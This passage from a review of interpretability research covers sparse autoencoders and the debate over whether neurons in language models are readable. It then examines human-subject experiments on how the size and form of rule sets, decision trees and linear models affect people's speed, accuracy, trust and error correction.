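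Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, a human rater scored neurons and latents out of 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12.

The penalty encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" and "is the word 'short'" as perpendicular unit vectors u and v. The activation for "sun" is u, and for "short" it is u + v. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each direction sets both to 1 for "short", which adds 2λ to the objective. It could instead use a single latent for "short" that points along u + v. That latent needs a value of √2 to reconstruct the activation, which adds about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct "sun" and "short" perfectly, so the second has the lower objective at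 any λ above zero. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower for the second version, which uses one for "short" instead of two.

The "begins with S" latent then stays off for "short". A reader who sees it respond to "sun", "sand" and "silver" will give it a label that is correct for almost every word, but won't know there are exceptions. Chanin and colleagues, who named this fault, found it in autoencoders trained on real language models.

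Two common proxies for an autoencoder's quality are how few latents it uses and how accurately it reconstructs the activations. SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, compares more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including practical ones such as removing particular knowledge from a model. Better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better practical results. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small sets of latents nested inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at keeping concepts separate. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also do well on common measures. Neither result depends on tests of human readers, and measures of readability normally use a language model to write and check the labels.

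Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that sparse autoencoders often do worse than methods that learn from labelled examples at detecting or changing a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made mainly because safety work there needs answers within months.

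### Neurons that may already be readable

All of these methods assume that the neurons of an ordinary network are hard to interpret. Several studies from 2026 dispute this, and if they were right, some of the special training would be unnecessary.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They scored each circuit C on its faithfulness:

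(score of C − score with everything removed) / (score of full model − score with everything removed)

The score measures how much more strongly the model predicts the right verb than the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the empty model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. Removing the circuit eliminated the model's tendency to predict the right verb over the wrong one.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, and circuits built from latents were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to two choices. Earlier studies had measured the output of an MLP layer, after it has mixed its neurons together, and measuring the neurons before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. They ranked neurons by that estimate rather than searching for the set that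 gave the best answers, which makes the false circuits that the replication found less likely.

This is evidence about size, but the 200 neurons could all be meaningless. A second experiment gives more evidence about meaning. On questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

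In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. He argues that neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts often started with one concept and expanded to others. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

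Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If he is right, changes meant to help deep networks learn improved interpretability more than most penalties designed to improve it.

But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. He accepts that it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's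 workings.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives more systematic evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Language-model agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second language model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the alternative passages were random text, which made the comparison easy.

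Even a low share of active neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many.

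| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts measure only size, so they don't contradict Cammarata's claim about single neurons. But they mean that nobody could simulate one step of such a model by reading its neurons, even if every neuron had a clear label. Circuits for narrow tasks can be much smaller because most of the neurons needed for ordinary text don't affect a choice between "is" and "are".

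In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 is active for questions about the fourth Gospel and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It adds the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if only its activations are considered. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, so understanding one neuron gives only part of the explanation.

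In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the model about as well as trained methods. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, so these tests measure how useful neurons are to software, and a person might find them harder to use.

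## Experiments on whether smaller models are easier to work through

Most of the evidence so far consists of counts and scores computed by software. In a smaller group of experiments, people answered questions about models of different sizes while researchers recorded their speed and accuracy. People generally took longer with larger models. The size of the slowdown depended on which part of the model was larger and what the question required, and the number of mistakes often hardly changed.

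### Memory and the length of a rule

Research on working memory gave reasons to expect that a model's size would matter. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the short-term store they use while reasoning. In 2001, Nelson Cowan put the limit nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. An item can be a chunk, which is several things someone already knows as a unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

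Jacob Feldman published a more specific result in 2000. People in his experiments learned categories defined by 41 types of logical rule, and the difficulty of a category rose in proportion to the length of the shortest formula for its rule. Suppose every object is either red or blue, and either round or square. "Red and round, or blue and round" has four terms but means "round", so its shortest formula has one. "Red and round, or blue and square" can't be shortened, so people should find it much harder to learn. Complexity penalties normally count a model's conditions as written. Feldman's result suggests that the length of the shortest equivalent version matters more to someone learning the rule, though a person following the longer version still has to read all of it.

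These findings are about material people hold in memory, but someone with a model on paper can look back at it. A limit of seven items therefore doesn't make a list of eight rules unreadable. To follow a decision tree, a reader only has to remember which question comes next. Memory matters more when the reader has to combine parts of the model, for example by adding up points or keeping track of exceptions from earlier rules.

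### Rule sets for aliens

Lage and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of complexity a penalty should target. (This study is separate from the 2018 paper on interpretability priors, though the two share several authors.) They wrote rule sets by hand to vary one property at a time. The rules described which foods an alien would like, or which medicines would suit its symptoms, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Each question was about a different alien, and an on-screen dictionary showed, for instance, which foods counted as grains.

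Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they read observations about the alien and chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation would change the verdict on a recommendation.

There were three experiments, each with a food version and a medicine version. The first varied the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's outcome. The second varied the number of cognitive chunks, which are newly defined concepts. For example, a rule set might define "bad weather" as "windy or snowing" and then use that name, or repeat "windy or snowing" every time. The third varied how often the same conditions appeared.

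Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 150 for each version, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed the responses of 367. They excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a single question. They also excluded anyone who didn't get all three questions right in one of two practice rounds, so the results describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

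The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds.

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | 2 to 10 lines |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 | 2 or 5 terms |
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 | +5.9 | 1 to 5 chunks |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 | – |
| One more appearance of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 | 2 to 5 appearances |

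The paper's tables contain 66 such estimates, including those for accuracy and ratings. Correcting for that many tests puts the cut-off for significance at about p = 0.0008. The effects of chunks and of naming them meet that cut-off in both versions, the two length effects meet it only for medicine, and repetition meets it in neither. The paper's text has the versions the other way round, with length significant only for food, and it reverses them in several other places too. Either the text or the table is probably mislabelled, and the figures here follow the table. The discrepancy matters little in practice because the estimates for the two versions are similar.

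Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one chunk to five added about 24. This comparison slightly exaggerates how much more time chunks take than lines, because participants had to use every chunk to reach the answer but could skim the lines for the ones that applied. An extra line that a reader must work through might well take more than a second.

Lage and colleagues had expected naming concepts to help, as Miller's chunks would suggest, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concept was written out in the rules. This is probably because "CIA" helps only because people already know it, whereas a new name is one more thing to look up. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers of the named version had to search two lines instead of one, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage. They also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues,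 in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. Inventing concepts to shorten rules can therefore reduce a length penalty but slow readers down.

Because repetition had only a weak effect, Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to concentrate on length and new concepts than on keeping rules separate, as Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec did with their overlap penalties. The data don't really support this. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for medicine is compatible with anything up to about five seconds per repetition. Repetition is also different from overlap, since two rules with no conditions in common can both apply to the same person, and the experiment didn't test how readers cope with that.

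No property of the rule sets significantly changed accuracy. The number of outcome terms in the medicine version came closest to significance, with p = 0.011 before correction. If that effect is real, going from two terms to five would lower a person's accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, a bigger difference than between two lines and ten. People also answered them significantly less accurately in five of the six experiments. Ratings of difficulty mostly followed response times, though people on Mechanical Turk also earn more per hour when they finish faster, which may have affected their ratings.

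### Counting operations

Researchers can't compare a rule set with a linear model by counting lines or chunks. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried a proxy that applies to any model, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In their example tree, an input that ends five questions deep takes 17 operations and one that ends ten deep takes 32. That is three per question plus two, so for trees the operation count depends only on the length of the path. For linear models and neural networks, the count consists mostly of multiplications and additions.

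The experiment had 1,000 participants, and the analysis covered the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The models used two to five features with names like "a" and "b". For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out the arithmetic step by step. Participants worked out the model's answer for one input, then said what it would be after a small change to one feature. For this second question, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

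| Model | Right on original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half the answers right on either question. With the network, people did better than guessing on the original input, but not detectably better after the input was changed. The worksheet let some of them simulate the network and compute an answer without giving them much idea of what the answer depended on.

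Slack and colleagues preregistered two predictions, that participants would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations increased. The prediction about time held for the original input, the changed input and the two together. Accuracy clearly fell with the operation count for trees, but there was no clear trend for regressions or networks. The abstract's broader claim that accuracy falls as operations increase therefore depends on the trees and on differences between kinds of model. The networks all needed more operations than the regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the operation count from the effect of the kind of model.

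The same problem affects their suggestion that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, because only networks were that large. A tree would need a path of about 33 questions to reach 100 operations, and following one might be tedious but not especially difficult.

### Single questions and whole trees

Slack and colleagues measured the work needed for one input, which can be small even in a large model. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, compared this work with the size of the whole tree. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into groups such as mammals, birds and fish. The participants were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students. Sixty-nine did the classification task, and 52 answered all 98 questions in the survey.

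Besides classifying an animal, participants had to say which of its features would need to change to put it in another class, check general statements against the tree, and find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that can't fly. The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of possible answers to each question in the tree, and what they called question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer. For classification, this is the length of the animal's path through the tree.

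Question depth had the strongest effect. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which question depth increased by one step while the tree's other properties stayed the same. Response time rose significantly in 13 of them and rated difficulty in 16. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but not on easy questions with answers near the top of the tree. The difference between the effects of question depth and the number of leaves was smaller for tasks that required reading more of the tree, such as finding the flightless birds.

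This supports Wu and colleagues' choice of average path length over node count for readers who follow one prediction at a time. It also fits the results on aliens, where people spent more time on chunks they had to use than on lines they could skip.

Ratings of whole trees gave a different ranking. Participants rated 11 trees for how easy they were to comprehend, and Piltaver and colleagues compared the average ratings with several proxies:

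| Proxy | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Number of answers per question | 0.17 |

They also proposed their own measure. For each leaf, it adds up the number of possible answers to every question on the path to that leaf. It then averages these sums over the leaves, weighting each leaf by how many examples reach it. Its correlation was 0.94. In a tree with only yes-or-no questions, this measure is exactly twice the average path length. Eleven trees are far too few to distinguish 0.94 from 0.97, so the ratings do little to settle whether to count leaves or measure paths.

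Participants also compared pairs of trees side by side, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 means equally comprehensible.

| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Drawn as a diagram, not plain text | 2.3 |
| 4 leaves, not 10 | 1.9 |
| Meaningful names, not arbitrary ones | 1.5 |
| Simple branches on the left, not in random order | 0.6 |
| Same number of leaves but different depth | 0.15 |

In the readers' opinion, then, printing a tree as text did slightly more harm than increasing its leaves from 4 to 10. Piltaver and colleagues also found that people were slower and less accurate when they had to check a negated statement, and that negation had a larger effect than any change to the tree. Penalties on leaves or paths don't account for the tree's layout or the statement's wording.

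They also don't account for differences between readers. On the hardest task, the experts got 89% of the answers right and the students 64%. The experts were data-mining specialists and the animals were familiar to everyone, so the difference probably reflects experience with decision trees more than knowledge of animals.

### Ordered rules, unordered rules and tables

Other experiments compared kinds of model rather than sizes. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, and in a "single-hit" table each case matches exactly one combination. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers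 recorded their speed, accuracy and confidence. Single-hit tables performed best. Piltaver and colleagues note that none of the students had used any of the formats before, and that the cases fell into only two classes.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec ran a user study to compare their decision sets with Bayesian rule lists. Lage and colleagues report that people described the model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately when they had a decision set.

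One could not have predicted this advantage from the number of rules. On medical data, the decision set had 12 rules and the rule list had 11. But the average rule had 3.2 conditions in the decision set and 8.5 in the list, if each rule in the list also includes the conditions of all the rules before it. This count measures the reader's work more realistically than the penalty in CORELS, which is the same for every rule regardless of its position. But it assumes that the reader wants to understand a rule in isolation, and someone who only wants a prediction can stop at the first rule that applies.

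Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found a similar difficulty with lists. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two approximations of a random forest that predicted diabetes: a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. Overall, the students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). One question about the list required noticing that only its first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

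The questions differed because they had to fit each model's structure, so one might have been harder. In a second comparison, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the students did about as well with a 15-node tree as with a smaller decision set. Unordered rules may be easier to use than ordered ones, but there is no evidence in this study that they are easier than a tree.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) used the same balancing task and included a neural network. Fifteen people worked out what each model would do in five situations. They were significantly faster with a tree or a decision list than with the network, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they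 would have given up on it. With so few participants, we can't conclude much about how trees compare with lists, but the difference between either one and the network was large.

Some recent work tries to define simplicity by what people find easy to understand. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) does this for problems in which a computer must pack items into bins. It proposes measuring how far a solution departs from the simple method a person might use, and how hard a bin's contents are to take in at a glance. A nearly full bin with two items should be easier to grasp than a half-full one with six. Both measures are still proxies, because a program can compute them from the solution alone, but they are based on findings about how people solve problems. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) takes a similar view, that "cognitive, rather than computational,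 simplicity" is what matters.

### Why time and accuracy can disagree

In several of these experiments, a more complex model took longer to use but didn't clearly lead to more mistakes. This is partly because people can work more slowly to avoid mistakes. Suppose a reader gets 2% of the questions in a tree wrong. They will reach the right leaf about 90% of the time on a five-question path and 82% of the time on a ten-question path. If they check every step and cut the error rate to 0.2%, those figures become 99% and 98%, so accuracy barely differs. But if checking doubles the time per question from two seconds to four, the longer path takes 20 seconds more than the shorter one, instead of 10.

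Lage and colleagues say that complexity mainly affected response time because their instructions put accuracy first. In pilot studies with a time limit, they found much lower accuracy, because people preferred to answer before time ran out. A nurse with 20 seconds to spare is closer to the participants in the pilot studies than to those in the main experiment, so a rule set that only slowed people down in the main experiment could cause errors on a ward.

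Differences in accuracy are also harder to detect when tasks are easy. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, 97.6% of the classification answers were right, which left almost no room for a smaller tree to improve on a larger one. Across their tasks, accuracy was roughly constant for questions that people answered in under 10 seconds and began to fall for those that took longer. Excluding people who fail the practice questions, as Lage and colleagues did, removes many of those most likely to make mistakes.

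Larger differences in model size do affect how accurately people work through a model. Wong and colleagues' annotators were right far more often with a sparse final layer than with a dense one. Lage and colleagues cite experiments on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people simulated longer models less accurately.

Response time has its own problems as a measure of effort. Some of Slack and colleagues' participants spent over 30 minutes on a neural network, probably because they feared losing their payment if they stopped. Outside an experiment, most people would have given up, leaving no response time to record. A longer time can also be a good sign. Lage and colleagues mention Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick and careful thinking, and suggest that a longer explanation might push people into the careful kind. A designer who minimised response time alone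 could favour models that people accept without much thought.

### How far the results extend

Nearly all of the models in these experiments were small. Lage and colleagues tested models of up to ten lines, not counting the definitions of chunks, and Piltaver and colleagues tested trees of up to 11 leaves. Exact search methods often produce sparse trees of about this size, so the results are useful for them. The trees that imitate Wu and colleagues' speech networks are well outside this range, with paths of about 30 questions, and sparse transformers are much further outside it.

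Extending the trend to larger models would be unwise. At one second per line, a rule set with 1,000 lines would take about 17 minutes for each answer, but a reader would probably search for the relevant words or stop trying. Lage and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. Designers need more help choosing between models of similar size, such as whether to add a few more rules or define a new concept. On the alien data, one new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six more lines.

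## When people understand or prefer larger models

People who can work through a small model quickly may still reject it, miss its mistakes or make no better decisions with it. Researchers have measured these outcomes separately, and small models have often done no better than larger models or models whose workings were hidden. Liking a model, finding it believable, catching its errors and making good decisions with it are different outcomes, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

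### Doctors who wanted longer explanations

Some of the earliest complaints about short models came from medicine. Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree program as too short. They preferred a naive Bayes model, which listed every feature of a case with its weight for or against the diagnosis. Nada Lavrač reported in 1999 that doctors favoured longer trees. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to short rules about heart disease. These were features that the rules didn't need for prediction but that differed greatly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these features, which a penalty on length would remove.

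Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of trees and rule models trained on two data sets. The students considered the larger models more comprehensible for data on labour contracts, and the smaller ones more comprehensible for data on contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference to prior knowledge: the students knew something about employment, so extra steps may have helped them follow the decision, whereas few knew how opticians choose lenses. This is plausible, but the two data sets could differ in many other ways, and the students gave opinions about the models without having to use them.

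In a 2014 review, Alex Freitas argued that size alone is a poor measure of comprehensibility because it covers a model's form and ignores its meaning. Piltaver and colleagues made the same criticism in *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation*, an early paper on their tree survey. Training can take some aspects of meaning into account. Michael Pazzani and colleagues showed in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity, meaning that a feature counts only in the direction the expert expects. Such a constraint would exclude the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

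### Whether shorter rules are more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate two ideas that people often conflate when they call a model "interpretable". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is easy to apply, and penalties on length favour it, but a description that also mentions tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a fuller idea of an elephant.

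To test whether people find shorter rules more plausible, one study asked paid online workers to compare pairs of rules on a five-point scale. The rules in each pair made the same prediction, applied to a similar number of examples and were about equally accurate, but one was longer. The correlation in the table (Kendall's τ) runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people tended to favour the longer rule.

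| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The correlations were statistically significant only for cities and mushrooms. People showed no preference for shorter rules on any subject. The evidence that they preferred longer rules is weaker than the p-values imply, because the analysis treated every judgement as independent even though the same workers judged several pairs. The strongest correlation also comes from only ten pairs.

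Part of the preference was a logical error. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People may also read "and" as adding groups together, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", so that a rule with more conditions seems to cover more cases instead of fewer.

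Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a harder entry quiz, in which workers had to notice that one rule contained contradictory conditions. The correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), but the one for mushrooms only fell to 0.28. The harder quiz also excluded more people (44% failed it for mushrooms, up from 13%), so it may have selected for general carefulness as well as for understanding "and".

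People may also overlook how much evidence supports a rule. In one pair of rules about films, the shorter predicted a bad rating for any English-language film and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The longer applied only to English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). With so few films, the second figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. When workers saw such figures, they favoured rules with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. Longer rules tend to cover fewer examples and fit them more closely, so people with this bias would often prefer longer rules.

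The content of the conditions mattered too. Other workers rated how relevant each condition was to the prediction, and for cities, a rule's plausibility correlated at 0.31 with the rating of its most relevant condition. One good condition may be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. In earlier work by Paulheim, people also trusted rules more when the conditions were related. They found a rule about a city's quality of living more acceptable when it combined being a European capital of culture with having many book publishers than when it combined the cultural title with the number of airlines founded there.

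This kind of coherence can be a training target. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) made a rule learner favour rules whose feature names were closely related in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The rules became more coherent without a significant loss of accuracy. Relatedness in WordNet is still a proxy, but unlike a count of conditions, it depends on what the conditions are about.

### Complete explanations and accurate mental models

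Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) examined what people understood rather than what they found convincing. In a small study of a music recommender, they varied how truthfully an explanation described the system (its soundness) and how much of the system it described (its completeness). Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. More complete explanations helped people form accurate mental models of the recommender and seemed more worth reading. People found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

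Kulesza's result counts against simplified explanations of large models much more than against small models. A small tree that imitates a neural network is unsound wherever the two disagree, and shortening it further will often make it less complete. But a rule list that makes the predictions itself, even one with only three rules, describes the whole model exactly.

### Visible models and overpriced apartments

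*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most careful experiments on whether people catch a model's errors. Across four experiments, each with predictions publicly registered in advance, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The main comparison had four versions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature model was

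price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added six smaller terms. With one exception, described below, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked.

After ten practice apartments, each participant worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The last two apartments had strange layouts. The researchers invented the first, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicted about $1.5 million for it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The second was a real apartment with one bedroom and two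 bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.2 million for it, and the eight-feature model predicted $1.1 million.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including some who saw no model at all. Its results differed by outcome:

- **Simulation.** People predicted the model's output best when they saw the two-feature model's coefficients. They did worst when they saw all eight coefficients, worse even than people who saw none.
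- **Reliance.** On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They would have been more accurate, on average, if they had simply copied either model's predictions.
- **Correcting errors.** On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients moved less far from the inflated prediction than people who couldn't.
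- **Quality of the estimates.** On ordinary apartments, any version of the model helped compared with having none. The versions differed little, except that people who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors.

People also said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the two-feature model's predictions more closely. The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high, in case New York's high prices had confused people, and the difference in confidence was not significant.

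The later experiments were designed to explain why seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the error. The table gives the results for the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 750 | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3: own estimate before seeing any model | 999 | None detected (p = 0.85) |
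| 4: no guess about the model, no warning | 397 | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4: no guess about the model, warning of an unusual layout | 403 | None detected (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, so they overlooked its odd layout. People may also have been anchoring, which means staying close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature model guessed accurately, so the number in front of them was near $1.5 million. Those who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, and anchoring on that lower number improved their final estimates.

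In the fourth experiment, participants made no guess, and showing them the model still did harm, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the difference was no longer detectable, which supports distraction as an explanation. The results were less decisive for an apartment with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The message again helped overall, but the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.10, so there may still have been a smaller effect.

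For the real two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's prediction in the first two experiments. But the paper reports that seeing them made people's final price estimates much worse in the first experiment (p < 0.001). These results are hard to reconcile, since anyone whose estimate lay between the sale price and the prediction could reduce their error only by moving further from the model.

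These experiments are strong evidence that people who can simulate a model may still not notice when it is wrong, but much weaker evidence about the effect of model size. The researchers dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment because the number of features hadn't seemed to affect error correction much, though their tables show a significant effect for the three-bathroom apartment in the second and third experiments (p = 0.04 and p = 0.001). They also tested only one linear model, with members of the public. People who saw the two-feature version knew that it ignored six of the facts they were shown, and may have trusted it less for that reason.

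The third experiment used another measure of reliance, "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. An earlier pilot did suggest a benefit of the visible two-feature model. People who had used it began to give estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, presumably because they had learned the two coefficients.

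### What people can predict and what they like

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared kinds of model rather than sizes, in two studies of 168 people each. School staff used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

Each person used one interpretable model and one black box, and saw a ranking of the features that mattered most to each model overall. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, either with no further information or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. For each model, people predicted the output for one case and named the most important feature.

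Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. In both studies, people rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Decision trees caused the most trouble when people had to name the most important feature. With the tree in the housing study, 30 people chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the grade. Bell and colleagues think many people picked the feature at the top of the tree, or one near the bottom, even though they had the feature ranking.

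The result is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it first appears. With about 160 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of nearly ten percentage points. People could also find the most important feature by reading the ranking, without understanding the rest of the model. Choosing the top question of a tree was also reasonable, since it is the only question applied to every case. The researchers concede that some people probably named the most important feature for the case in front of them instead of for the whole model.

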